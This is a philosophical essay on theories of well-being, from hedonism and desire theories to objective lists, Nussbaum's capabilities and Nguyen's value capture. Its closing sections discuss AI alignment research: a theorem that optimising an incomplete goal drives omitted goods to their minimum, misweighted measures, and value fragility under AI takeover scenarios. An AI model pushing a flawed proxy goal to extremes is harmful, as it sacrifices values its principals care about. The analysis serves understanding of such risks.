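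A second objection, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, is harder to answer. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true should still choose a real life over an equally happy simulated one, in case she is wrong. A forced choice between equally happy lives may therefore reflect only a small doubt about hedonism. This weakens the inference from survey answers, but it does not affect a reader who considers the two businessmen and judges that one life is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement distorts even that comparison, because a real life can do some good in the world and a simulated one cannot. Their objection has less force against Kagan's case if both businessmen do equally useful work.

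Other experiments do not involve machines. Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron (2019) described a cheerful man whose family and friends secretly despise him, and asked people to rate his life before and after they learned this. The ratings depended mostly on how he felt, but the truth about his situation also mattered, more so when people rated whether he had a "good life" than whether he was "happy". *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, varied the happiness, desires and success of a painter called Richard one at a time. All three affected people's judgement of how well his life had gone for him, and happiness had an especially strong effect. If ordinary judgement is evidence here, it supports the hedonist claim that pleasure matters a great deal, but counts against the claim that nothing else does.

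### Two ways to keep hedonism

A hedonist can accept that many people intuitively think reality matters, and explain why without supposing they are right. People who aim directly at their own pleasure tend to get less of it, because they cannot become absorbed in a game or a book. Believing that activities and friendships are worth having for their own sake therefore brings more pleasure, so on this account people would believe that reality matters whether or not it does.

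The reply shows that a hedonist can be consistent, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree. She also has to explain why she trusts the intuition that pleasure is good but dismisses the intuition about reality, which may be just as strong. She might say that we know pleasure is good directly from feeling it. That would support the claim that pleasure is good, but not the disputed claim that nothing else is.

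Fred Feldman described a second option in 2004. He treats pleasure as an attitude, being pleased that something is so, which means a person can take pleasure in truths or in falsehoods. Suppose pleasure in a truth counts in full and pleasure in a falsehood counts for a tenth. If each of Kagan's businessmen has 100 units of pleasure, all of it in being loved and respected, then the life of the first man, who is right about this, is worth 100, and the life of the second, who is wrong, is worth 10. Fanciullo (2020) considers a related amendment, on which the objective worth of what a person enjoys affects its value for her.

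These theories are still exact and give the right verdict about the two businessmen, but they can't explain it by pleasantness alone. An ordinary hedonist thinks that pleasure is good because it is pleasant. The deceived man's pleasure is just as pleasant as the other's, so on Feldman's amended view something besides pleasantness makes a life go better. The theorist still lists only pleasure as good, but she has added a second source of value as a multiplier, and no one could work out the figure of a tenth by studying pleasure.

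### The desire theory

Bentham and Mill argued for hedonism partly from the claim that pleasure is the only thing people want for its own sake. Heathwood notes that this argument also needs the premise that whatever a person wants for its own sake is good for her. But anyone who accepts that premise has reason to treat desire as more basic than pleasure, because if people want anything else for its own sake, that will be good for them too.

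According to the desire theory, it is good for a person when something she wants for its own sake happens, and bad for her when it doesn't. In the simplest version, the value of her life is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus the total strength of her frustrated ones. A desire is satisfied if the thing she wants happens, even if she feels no satisfaction or never finds out.

Heathwood's best example in support of the theory is a woman who wants to climb the world's highest mountains and cares little about pleasure. Her life seems to go well if she reaches the summits, even if she spends much of it cold and frightened. The theory also explains what is wrong with the experience machine, since someone who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by seeming to write one. Economists found desires easier to work with than feelings because they could infer desires from people's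 choices.

But people want things that have nothing to do with their own lives. In a well-known case of Parfit's, often told as a meeting on a train, you talk to a gravely ill stranger and come to want very much for her to recover. You never meet her or hear of her again, but years later she recovers. The simple desire theory implies that her recovery improves your life, which is hard to believe.

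One response is to count only desires about one's own life. Heathwood objects that the Red Sox winning baseball's World Series was surely good for their fans, though the fans' desire was about a team. T. M. Scanlon proposed counting aims instead of desires, which excludes the stranger's recovery because you never made it your aim. But this also excludes the Red Sox's win, since winning was not the fans' aim either. Aims also don't seem to explain what is bad about suffering, which hurts people whether or not it interferes with anything they are trying to do.

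### Which desires should count?

Simply adding up satisfied desires causes problems even if we count only desires about a person's own life. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and unlimited supply will always satisfy. If each craving has a strength of 10, a thousand mornings add 10,000 to the value of the addict's life, but almost nobody thinks this is a reason to start taking the drug.

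The usual solution is to give priority to global desires, meaning desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. Most people want not to become addicts, and this desire outweighs the cravings. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that theories equating well-being with life satisfaction are global desire theories, and that these are the only theories on which each person decides what makes her own life go well.

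People can decide badly, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised in a monastery who can remain a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what the other lives would be like, and one of them might have suited him much better. A simpler example is someone who wants to drink what is in her glass, not knowing that it is acid.

Many desire theorists therefore count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought about them clearly. This deals with the acid, but a person may not actually have the desires she would have if informed. With perfect powers of appreciation I might want caviar and experimental music, both of which I actually hate, and getting them would do me no good. The encyclopedia concludes that a desire counts only if the person actually has it and would keep it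 when fully informed. The orphan is then a problem again, since he has no actual desire to be a gardener.

Requiring desires to be well informed also doesn't rule out some very strange ones. John Rawls described a man with great mathematical talent who knows all his options and wants above all to count blades of grass. As in the argument against hedonism, we can compare him with another mathematician whose desires are just as strong, informed and satisfied, but who wants to prove theorems and raise a family. The two lives are equal in desire satisfaction, yet many people think the second is better. Rawls accepted that counting grass is what is good for the man if he is not neurotic and really wants to do it.

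Preferences that have adapted to deprivation are a more serious problem, because they are common. The social theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He argued that people often adjust what they want to what they can get, without noticing. Sen applied the point to poverty and the position of women. A destitute person may learn to want so little that small comforts satisfy her, and a utilitarian who measures well-being by satisfied desires will record her as doing well. Martha Nussbaum wrote about a female labourer in the Indian state of Kerala who carried bricks for years, without protest, for less pay than men received.

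Hedonists face the same difficulty if the deprived person is content. They can often reply that she is in pain, hungry or exhausted, even if she doesn't complain. A desire theorist can make a similar reply if the person would still like more but has stopped hoping for it. Neither reply works if she really no longer minds being deprived.

People can sometimes adapt their desires to their circumstances without distorting them. A dancer who gives up performing at fifty and comes to love teaching has adapted in this way, and few people would discount her new desires. Elster distinguished adjusting one's desires without noticing from deliberately shaping one's own character. But a poor woman might also deliberately stop wanting an education she will never get. If her life is still worse without it, the way she formed her desires cannot explain why.

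Critics of informed-desire theories object that defenders cannot say which desires to discount without already knowing what is good. Heathwood reports the suspicion that these defenders are secretly objective list theorists, who hold that certain things are good for people whatever they want. Defenders can reply by defining information as non-evaluative facts and clear thinking as logic and vivid imagination, then accepting whatever desires survive. Such a theory uses no outside standards, but it may imply that the grass-counter and the woman who has ceased to mind live well. A defender can reach the verdicts most people expect by adding that no one who thinks clearly could want such a life, but her idea of clear thinking then includes caring about the right things.

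The encyclopedia makes a more general objection, taken from Aristotle, that we want things because we think they are good, not the other way round. Someone who wants to write a great novel would be surprised to hear that its value to her lay in satisfying her desire. This is persuasive about novels but less so about supporting a baseball team, where it is easier to believe that the desire comes first.

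### The appeal to unity

Monists have a reply that does not depend on any single case. Anyone who responds to the businessman or the grass-counter by adding truth and achievement to pleasure has to explain why these goods belong together and how much of one makes up for the loss of another. A hedonist or desire theorist can answer both questions from her existing theory. She can also explain why what is good for someone depends so much on the person. Heathwood gives the example of a carpenter who loves his work and softball but finds intellectual study completely hollow. It is hard to believe that his life would go better if he dutifully studied organic chemistry.

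The carpenter example gives good reason to doubt that knowledge benefits people who don't care about it, but it doesn't show that caring about something, or enjoying it, is enough to make it good. A person's interest in something might be necessary for it to benefit them but not sufficient, in which case the intuitive judgements about both the carpenter and the deceived businessman could be correct. Hedonists also have to be careful with this example, because the mountaineer cares as little about pleasure as the carpenter does about chemistry.

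Unity is an advantage in a theory of value, because a unified theory explains why its goods are good and a bare list does not. But the explanation has to be true, and the argument from an omitted good is evidence that it isn't. If two lives contain the same pleasure and one is better, pleasure cannot explain the difference, whatever else it explains.

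## Lists of goods and whether a list can be complete

If pleasure alone cannot explain why the deceived businessman has the worse life, the obvious remedy is to add the goods he lacks. Objective list theorists do this, listing goods that benefit people whether or not they want them. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, suggests loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, defends nearly the same five. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

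### How goods get onto a list

Hooker tests a candidate for the list of goods by imagining two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of it. If that life is no better for the person living it, the candidate fails. If it is better, he still has to rule out other explanations. For example, more achievement might improve a life only because success is enjoyable. Hooker answers that people often give up pleasure and friends to achieve something, and that some never learn that they succeeded. So we can imagine extra achievement without extra pleasure, and he thinks it still makes the life better.

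Hooker finds this test inconclusive for living a morally good life, so he asks instead whether we feel sorry for people who haven't lived one. We feel sorry for someone with no friends or no freedom but, he thinks, not for someone who has lived immorally. Blame might be preventing sympathy, though Hooker points out that we can blame people we love and still feel sorry for them. He tentatively leaves morality off his list. But in Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates calls a man who kills unjustly pitiable, so not everyone shares the reaction Hooker describes.

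List theorists also have to avoid counting one good twice. Fletcher suggests that when knowledge seems good for someone, she actually benefits from achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue. Hooker classes the appreciation of beauty as a kind of knowledge, if beauty is objective. Similar reasoning could reduce friendship to a kind of achievement, since staying friends with a moody and self-destructive man for decades is quite an achievement. Hooker replies that a good adds less to a life that already has plenty of it. A friendless life full of achievements would gain enormously from one friend, which would be odd if friendship were merely another achievement.

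### Listing goods and explaining them

Fletcher distinguishes enumerative theories, which list the things that are good for people, from explanatory theories, which explain why they are good. The Ten Commandments, for example, list wrong acts, while divine command theory explains that acts are wrong because God forbids them. On this classification, hedonism is an enumerative theory with one item, and desire theory is explanatory.

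Critics ask why a list includes some goods and not others. A single reason that covered every item would turn the theory into a form of monism, but without one the list looks arbitrary. Fletcher replies that "all explanation stops somewhere", and that a hedonist would also struggle to explain why pleasure, and only pleasure, is good. The reply is fair, but Fletcher still has six unexplained goods, while the hedonist has one.

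Perfectionists explain the items on such a list by holding that things are good for human beings because they develop or express human nature. On this view, friendship, knowledge and autonomy are good for us because we are social, intelligent and able to choose. But people also have a natural capacity for cruelty and deceit. A perfectionist has to define human nature in a way that leaves these out, and she can't do it by asking which capacities are worth developing, because her answer would rely on the list of goods that her account of human nature is supposed to explain.

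Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, tries to explain the list without a full theory of human nature. He says that the goods on it are desirable, and that something is desirable if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who get it welcome it, even if they did not want it before.
3. The satisfaction it gives lasts.
4. People who have not noticed how it benefits them can come to appreciate it.
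5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

Reichlin arrives at a list of goods: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. He doubts that pleasure as such belongs on the list, because it rarely gives lasting satisfaction.

The conditions seem too easy to meet. A secure income arguably satisfies all five, yet it is good only as a means. The conditions also look more like evidence of value than an explanation of it. Reichlin himself says that people's desires reveal a good's value rather than create it. He explains the value of friendship by appealing to the fact that we are social animals, which is close to what a perfectionist would say.

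### "And nothing else"

Someone can agree that friendship, achievement and pleasure are good and still add other goods, so a complete list has to end with "and nothing else". Suppose Clara has more friendship than Dan, and they have equal achievement and pleasure. Without the closing clause, we can conclude only that her life is better in one respect. His might still be better overall if it contains more of some unlisted good. So a list theorist needs the clause whenever she judges one life better overall. Hedonists need it too, and include it when they say that *only* pleasure is good.

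The clause is hard to justify. A theorist can test candidates one at a time, but only those she has thought of. Fletcher explains how to test autonomy, love, freedom and aesthetic appreciation, but leaves the testing for another occasion. A theorist can also show that an apparent addition falls under something already listed, as Hooker does with beauty, but this too works only case by case.

An explanation of why things are good could do more to show that a list is complete, because it might exclude everything that lacks the right feature. A perfectionist with a full inventory of the capacities that make up human nature could derive a closed list of goods from it. She would then have to defend the claim that human nature includes these capacities and no others, which is at least partly a question for biology and psychology. Reichlin's conditions also exclude things, but he leaves his list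 open because new circumstances may produce a new item that meets them.

A complete theory also needs a list of bads, and Fletcher says that his list of goods is only half a theory. The bads may not simply be the opposites of the goods. In *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, Rice argues that false beliefs, unhealthy relationships and failed projects can have bad effects or prevent someone from having a basic good, but do not directly make a life worse.

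### Whether every finite list must fail

Even if every list of goods so far has left something out, it doesn't follow that the next one will or that every finite list must, though critics sometimes draw the latter conclusion. Before 1781 every list of the planets left out Uranus, yet the number of planets is finite. There is some evidence that past lists of goods have been incomplete. Fletcher omits autonomy, Hooker omits virtue and Reichlin omits both virtue and self-respect, so at most one of their lists can be complete. But a list may also be wrong because it includes too much.

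Critics need a stronger premise to show that every finite list of goods must be incomplete, and they usually argue that new practices create new goods. Nobody could play a beautiful chess endgame before chess existed, and people will keep inventing things to do. The argument works only if, for any finite list, some possible practice would create a basic good that falls under none of its items.

Chess does not support that premise. Imagine two lives with equal achievement, pleasure, friendship and knowledge, one spent on chess and the other on Go. Neither seems better because of its game. Chess gave people a new way to get goods that already existed, and the same seems true of jazz and mountaineering.

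Autonomy is a more promising example. Hooker thinks it requires a variety of important options, and someone born into a village with one trade and one religion has very few. It seems more natural to say that autonomy would have been good for the villagers too, and that they lacked it, than to say that societies with more choice created a new good. Even if autonomy was once new, a few new goods would not be an endless supply. No one has given a strong reason to believe the premise, though it may still be true, since nobody can examine practices that don't yet exist.

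A list can cover new practices only if its terms are broad, and broad terms take judgement to apply. Hooker counts only *significant* achievement and *important* knowledge. He follows Hurka in holding that extended and difficult achievements are more significant than narrow and easy ones. An exact count of every blade of grass in a city's parks would take years and be very difficult, but Reichlin rejects it, while accepting stamp collecting, because a goal must have "a recognizable place in human life". A list that depends on such phrases may well be complete, but it is not a formal theory, because its verdicts require further judgement.

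An endless supply of new goods would not rule out every formal theory. The desire theory can be stated in one sentence, yet it covers anything that anyone might want.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities and Sen's refusal

Nussbaum and Sen both judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and to be. A woman who has the legal right to vote but faces violence if she leaves her home lacks the capability to take part in politics. Nussbaum and Sen disagree about whether this approach needs a definite list. Nussbaum (2003) argues in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that it does. Her list has ten items: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment.

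Martha Nussbaum's main reason for listing central capabilities is that "more freedom" is too vague a goal. Some freedoms limit others, some are trivial and some are bad, so a government has to know which to protect. She also wants to specify a minimum that a just society owes every citizen. Comparing countries' health and schooling, as development reports do, doesn't determine how much of either a citizen is entitled to. And since people adapt their preferences to unjust conditions, she thinks the minimum must be partly independent of what they currently want. She starts from human dignity and asks what a life worthy of it requires.

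In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) declines to supply a fixed list of capabilities. People assess capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or defending human rights, and he thinks they should select and weigh the relevant ones through public discussion in each context. A "fixed and final" list for every purpose would also leave no room for later progress in understanding. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* he adds that the discussion should extend across national borders.

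Nussbaum's and Sen's positions are closer than they sound. Nussbaum calls her list tentative and open to revision, and in *Creating Capabilities* she declines to offer a comprehensive account of value. She therefore doesn't claim that the list is complete, and a society could secure all ten capabilities and still lack something valuable. Sen does not deny that some capabilities matter more than others. They disagree about whether a philosopher should propose the list before the public has discussed it.

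Nussbaum seems to have the better case for constitutional guarantees, because a court cannot enforce an entitlement that nobody has specified. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, also points out that Sen treats public deliberation as valuable without waiting for deliberation to establish that it is. Sen is therefore committed in advance to the value of at least one thing. His warning is more persuasive against using one list for every purpose, but Nussbaum does not propose that.

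### Why a correct list does not rank lives

Suppose someone found the correct list of goods, and it contained only pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Suppose too that we could measure how much of each a life contained.

| | Pleasure | Knowledge | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Bea | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If we add the amounts, Ada's life is better, by 17 to 12. If a unit of knowledge or friendship counts for twice as much as a unit of pleasure, Bea's is better, by 20 to 18. Hooker's view that each good has diminishing returns could also reverse the order. For example, if the value of a good is the square root of its amount, Ada gets 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 and Bea gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. All three calculations use the same list. Fletcher acknowledges that his list leaves the relative importance of its items open.

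Weights and diminishing returns would still not be enough if G. E. Moore was right about what he called organic wholes. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, he thought that a beautiful object no one perceives and mere consciousness each have little value, but that appreciating a beautiful object is among the greatest goods.

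Cal, like Bea, has 4 units of each good. Bea's pleasure comes from her friends and from what she is learning. Cal's comes from hot baths, and he rarely enjoys his friends' company or his studies. If the combination in Bea's life is worth an extra 3, her life comes to 15 and his to 12. Changing the weights of the three goods could not produce that difference, because Bea and Cal have the same amount of each.

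A theorist can add the values of combinations of goods to her theory. Three goods can combine in four ways, as three pairs and one trio, and Fletcher's six can combine in 57. She could list all 57 values, but she would first have to determine each one. The order of events may matter too. Heathwood notes that some pluralists think a life is better if it improves over time, or if later accomplishments redeem early tragedies.

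The philosopher Joseph Raz went further and made the combination essential. He held that well-being consists in the wholehearted and successful pursuit of worthwhile goals, so a pleasure unconnected with a person's pursuits adds nothing to it. Hooker agrees that such a life is best but thinks the parts also count separately. He says that someone who starts to have more pleasant dreams every night is slightly better off, even though they were not pursuing anything. This seems right, and it means a theory has to assign value to the parts as well as the combinations.

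### Goods that leave a person cold

Raz's requirement of engagement addresses a common complaint about lists. In 1986 Peter Railton wrote that what is good for a person must connect with something she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Otherwise she would be alienated from her own good. On this view, intellectual study is not good for the carpenter who finds it hollow, unless a rational and aware carpenter would find something attractive in it.

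Fletcher answers by listing only goods that include a positive attitude. Nobody can have a friend without caring about someone, or achieve a goal without aiming at it. The attitude is part of the good, but wanting something is not enough to make it good, so Fletcher avoids the desire theorist's problem with the stranger on the train. Reichlin objects that a person who wants her friend to be happy may never have wanted friendship. Reichlin himself replies that most reasonable people come to value the listed goods once they experience them. He admits that some never will, and says that such a good may matter less in their lives.

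Hooker accepts that people can benefit from something they resent. He imagines a woman who resents a relationship for years and then realises it was the most significant thing in her life. Her distress was a real loss, but he thinks the relationship was good for her all along. The example is persuasive partly because she changes her mind. Hooker holds that the relationship would have benefited her even if she had never changed her mind, and Railton's complaint is much harder to dismiss in that case.

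Other theories also face the alienation objection. Fletcher describes an ascetic who tries to avoid pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. According to hedonism, any pleasure he feels is still good for him. Alwood (2023) argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory of well-being must allow some alienation. If so, the objection cannot rule out all list theories, but it still counts against any list on which a person could have every good and care about none of them.

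### Pluralism in the science of well-being

Social scientists who measure well-being have not agreed on what it is either. Mitchell and Alexandrova, in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, describe five main traditions, which define well-being as happiness, life satisfaction, flourishing, the satisfaction of preferences or quality of life. Each has its own measures. Happiness researchers may ask people how they feel at several moments of the day, while quality-of-life indices combine factors such as health, education and income. Anthropologists often start without a definition and learn what a good life means to the people they study.

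Mitchell and Alexandrova worry that life satisfaction is crowding out the rest. A survey can measure it with one question, and people answer easily. Economists can then estimate an equation of the form

*W* = *α* + *βx* + *ε*,

where *W* is a person's reported well-being, *x* stands for circumstances such as her income or job, *β* measures how strongly each circumstance is associated with *W*, *α* is a constant and *ε* covers everything unmeasured. Researchers used this framework to weigh the costs and benefits of ending Britain's Covid-19 lockdown. Critics doubt that people can sum up so much about their lives in one answer, and suspect that the answers partly reflect their culture. Sen's point about adaptation to deprivation applies to these answers as well.

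Mitchell and Alexandrova defend a pluralism that goes beyond listing several goods. They count Fletcher as a monist in one respect, because he still assumes that "well-being" refers to the same thing in every context. They deny that well-being has a single essence, and argue that both scientists and philosophers should keep several concepts in use. The economist Richard Layard, by contrast, has claimed that a government cannot have coherent policies unless it judges everything against one concept.

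Layard is right that someone has to decide when the measures conflict, for instance if a policy makes people more satisfied but less healthy. Using life satisfaction alone settles the conflict by giving health no weight except through its effect on people's answers. That is a substantive claim about value and needs its own defence. But having several useful measures does not show that there are several kinds of well-being. A doctor comparing cancer treatments may need to record pain and mobility, and a finance ministry comparing regions may need a short survey question, even if both are measuring parts of the same thing.

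## What happens when an incomplete statement of value is used as a target

A finance ministry can compare regions with a one-question survey even if the question leaves something out. If people in one region are healthier than their answers suggest, officials can correct the comparison with other figures. The omission matters more once officials try to raise the scores, because they then have a reason to spend less on anything that doesn't affect people's answers. So even if no list of goods is complete, the harm an omission does depends partly on how people use the list.

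### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen studies what happens to people who pursue simple measures. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends, hoping for museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they put steps first because they had a clear number for steps and none for art or friendship, not because they had decided that steps mattered more.

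He defines value capture by three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
2. Their surroundings present an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
3. They adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

A person is not captured if she counts her steps for a few months, asks whether she feels any better and changes the target if she doesn't. An academic may be captured without noticing if she still says she cares about truth but judges each of her articles by its citations. The definition applies whether or not the person consented, and many people buy a Fitbit because they want the number to motivate them.

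A step count does well on two of the four tests for a theory of value, since anyone can follow it and it takes one line to state. It fails the test of right verdicts in cases such as an evening at the opera, which is worthwhile but adds few steps. Nguyen gives several reasons why people adopt such measures anyway. Numbers are easy to process, and psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe what they can process easily, even when the only difference is a more legible font. A clear score also brings some of the pleasure of a game, in which players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing.

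Measures have a further advantage when people have to justify themselves to others. An applicant can defend her choice of university to a stranger by giving its rank, but would struggle to explain why its atmosphere suits her. Nguyen saw this when he joined a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. In his slightly fictionalised account, the campaigners agreed to seek 5 per cent more faculty posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creative work, but it was not among their goals because nobody could track creativity over the years.

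Nguyen identifies the harm as a poor fit between people and their values. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs and try to do them with control, and he came home from trips restored. Someone captured by the difficulty scale would not have made that change. Nguyen leaves open whether shaping one's own values is good in itself. He argues only that values people adjust in light of experience tend to suit them better.

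He doubts that better measures would solve the problem, because institutions need measures that people in different places can apply in the same way. The English once measured land in hides, each enough to support a family. A hide's size varied with the soil, so only someone with local knowledge could say how many hides a valley contained. A distant official can check acres much more easily, although acres are a worse guide to what the land is worth to the people living on it. A measure that reflected what each person gets out of exercise would be as hard to administer as the hide.

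Nguyen's argument assumes that people left to adjust their own values will usually do it well, but they sometimes do it badly. The woman who stops wanting an education she will never get has also fitted her values to her circumstances, and an outside measure such as years of schooling would at least record what she lacks. Nguyen accepts that adopting a ready-made value can be worthwhile despite what is lost, but he objects that people see the convenience more clearly than what they give up.

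He says this happened to him too. In an interview around the release of his book *The Score* in January 2026, he said he had gone into philosophy for questions about the meaning of life, learned in graduate school to care about the status of journals, and ended up writing philosophy that bored him. Daily Nous quoted the interview in *Value Capture in Philosophy*.

### The law-school rankings

Nguyen's main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of *US News & World Report* magazine's rankings of American law schools. They studied online discussions between prospective students and followed what happened to the schools. According to Nguyen's summary of their findings, before the rankings existed, students compared schools by reading about their missions, visiting and talking to people. Some schools concentrated on legal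 research, some on corporate law and some on serving poor communities nearby, so choosing between them made students think about what they wanted from a legal career.

Once the rankings appeared, most students chose schools mainly by rank. The formula gives most weight to the grades and admission-test scores of incoming students and to the employment rate of graduates, and none to helping a local community. A school that kept serving its community fell in the rankings, and then lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools have since abandoned their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula.

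The findings about schools don't depend on anyone's values having changed. A dean who still cared about the local community would have had to do much the same things to keep her school open. The schools are therefore a good example of harm from an incomplete target but a poor one of value capture. Nguyen's case for capture rests on the students. Espeland and Sauder found that a majority of students seemed to care about the rankings directly, though some were responding to employers who care about them. These motives are hard to tell apart in online discussions, because students who value rank for its own sake will write much the same things as those who want it to get a job. People who discuss admissions online may also be unusually interested in rank.

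Nguyen takes an example with weaker incentives from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The committee behind the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries, published it with a long report warning that the ranking grossly oversimplified quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and became very concerned about their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. They may still have wanted the prestige.

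### How much is lost when one good is left out

Suppose a city has 12 units of resources to divide among four goods, and each unit buys one unit of any good. The city's official measure omits the fourth good, so officials who maximise the measure give that good nothing and the other three 4 units each.

The harm done by the omission depends on how the four goods combine. If the value of an outcome is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, the best division is 3 units each, which is worth 4 × √3, or about 6.93. The officials' division is worth 3 × √4 + 0 = 6, a loss of about 13 per cent. If value is instead the product of the four amounts, the best division is again 3 units each, worth 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, but the officials' division is worth 4 × 4 × 4 × 0 = 0. If value were the sum of the amounts, both divisions would be worth 12 and the omission would do no harm.

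In the plain sum, gaining a unit of one good fully makes up for losing a unit of another. With square roots, it only partly makes up for the loss, because each further unit of the same good adds less. In the product, no amount of the other goods makes up for having none of the fourth.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such omissions. The paper is about a designer who gives an AI system a goal, but the mathematics applies equally to a city or a person. The result assumes that the value of an outcome depends on several goods, that more of any good makes the outcome better, and that limited resources force trade-offs between goods. It also assumes that the measure omits at least one good but rises with each good it includes, and that someone raises the measure as far as possible.

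If this process settles on a final outcome, every omitted good ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, giving up a little more of it to get more of a listed good would still raise the measure.

Their main theorem concerns how bad the result can get. Choose any level of value *u*, however low. The theorem states a condition under which pursuing any such measure to the limit leads to an outcome worth *u* or less, provided that some omitted good can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every *u*, the set of possible outcomes worth at least *u* is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than *u*. The proof that this condition is sufficient is short:

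1. Because the set is compact, one of the outcomes worth at least *u* has the highest score on the measure. Call it *s*.
2. Starting from *s*, take a little more from an omitted good and spend it on a listed one. If the omitted good has room to fall, the new outcome is possible and scores higher than *s*.
3. No outcome worth at least *u* scores higher than *s*. So anyone who pushes the measure to its limit ends up with an outcome worth less than *u*.

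They also prove the converse, that without compactness the guarantee fails.

The theorem shows that the damage depends both on how far one good makes up for another and on how much of one it takes to produce the other. Even when value is a plain sum, it can fall without limit if each extra unit of a listed good uses up steadily more of an unlisted one. Suppose value is income plus health, and producing *x* units of income uses up *x*² units of health. One unit of income then gives 1 − 1 = 0, and ten units give 10 − 100 = −90, but someone who counts only income still has no reason to stop.

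The second step assumes that the omitted good can keep falling, but many goods have a minimum. A person can't have fewer than zero friends, and in the city example the fourth good stopped at zero. When value was the sum of the goods' square roots, that outcome was still worth 6. Unlimited loss is therefore an idealisation, but losing one good entirely can still reduce total value to zero, as it does when value is the product of the goods.

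A measure that includes every good can still be harmful. The philosopher Sven Neth, whose *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) discusses when it is harmful to maximise a simplified measure, objected that the theorem covers only measures that leave a good out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines measures that include every good but weigh them wrongly. Suppose the city counts each unit of the first good as 100 points and each unit of the others as 1. To maximise the score, its officials will spend all 12 units on the first good. If each good is worth the square root of the units spent on it, the result is worth √12, about 3.46, which is worse than leaving a good out of the measure. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful measures of this kind exist under fairly general conditions, but not that anyone is likely to adopt one.

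### Yudkowsky's fragility claim

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, made the much stronger claim that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. The online entry *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a friend's telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect you to someone who is 90 per cent like your friend. The entry also describes a future that preserves every human value except novelty, in which people might relive one ideal experience for ever.

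The claim holds only if value behaves more like the product than like the sum of square roots. Comparing value to a telephone number assumes this, since nine digits are useless without the tenth. Novelty is a better example, because endless repetition would plausibly drain the value from everything else. Other goods don't seem to work this way. A future with friendship, knowledge and novelty but no music would be poorer, but it is hard to believe it would be worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky thinks more than one good is essential, but he does not need all of them to be. If we don't know which are essential, leaving out any good carries some risk of losing nearly everything.

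His argument also requires that someone pursue the incomplete goals very hard. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes this condition in *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), where he defines fragility as slightly different values leading in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Cross and colleagues give an example in which two trains approach a junction whose switches have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. A faulty measure gives the first three the same values but gives the crash a 1. Picking a setting at random would cause a crash a quarter of the time, while always picking the highest score would cause one every time, although three of the four scores are correct.

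A commenter in the forum discussion *On the fragility of values* objected that people can produce a lot of something without aiming at it. Nobody is trying to maximise carbon dioxide, for example, yet the modern world emits a great deal of it. Similarly, people who aim only at friendship will probably also produce trust. This is a fair objection to the theorem's assumption that goods compete with one another. But the link between a listed good and an omitted one can fail when people pursue the listed good hard enough. Most people who feel loved are loved, but the people around Kagan's second businessman made him feel loved without loving him.

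### Using an incomplete measure anyway

Nguyen agrees that large institutions need shared measures. He thinks that reducing carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates are worth pursuing through precise common targets, even if some nuance is lost. He sees much less benefit in everyone sharing one definition of success in exercise, music or family life. He therefore proposes "value federalism", modelled on the way a country makes some laws nationally and others city by city. This is sensible advice for someone deciding which values to adopt, but it helps the dean less, because the dean never adopted the ranking and had to follow it anyway.

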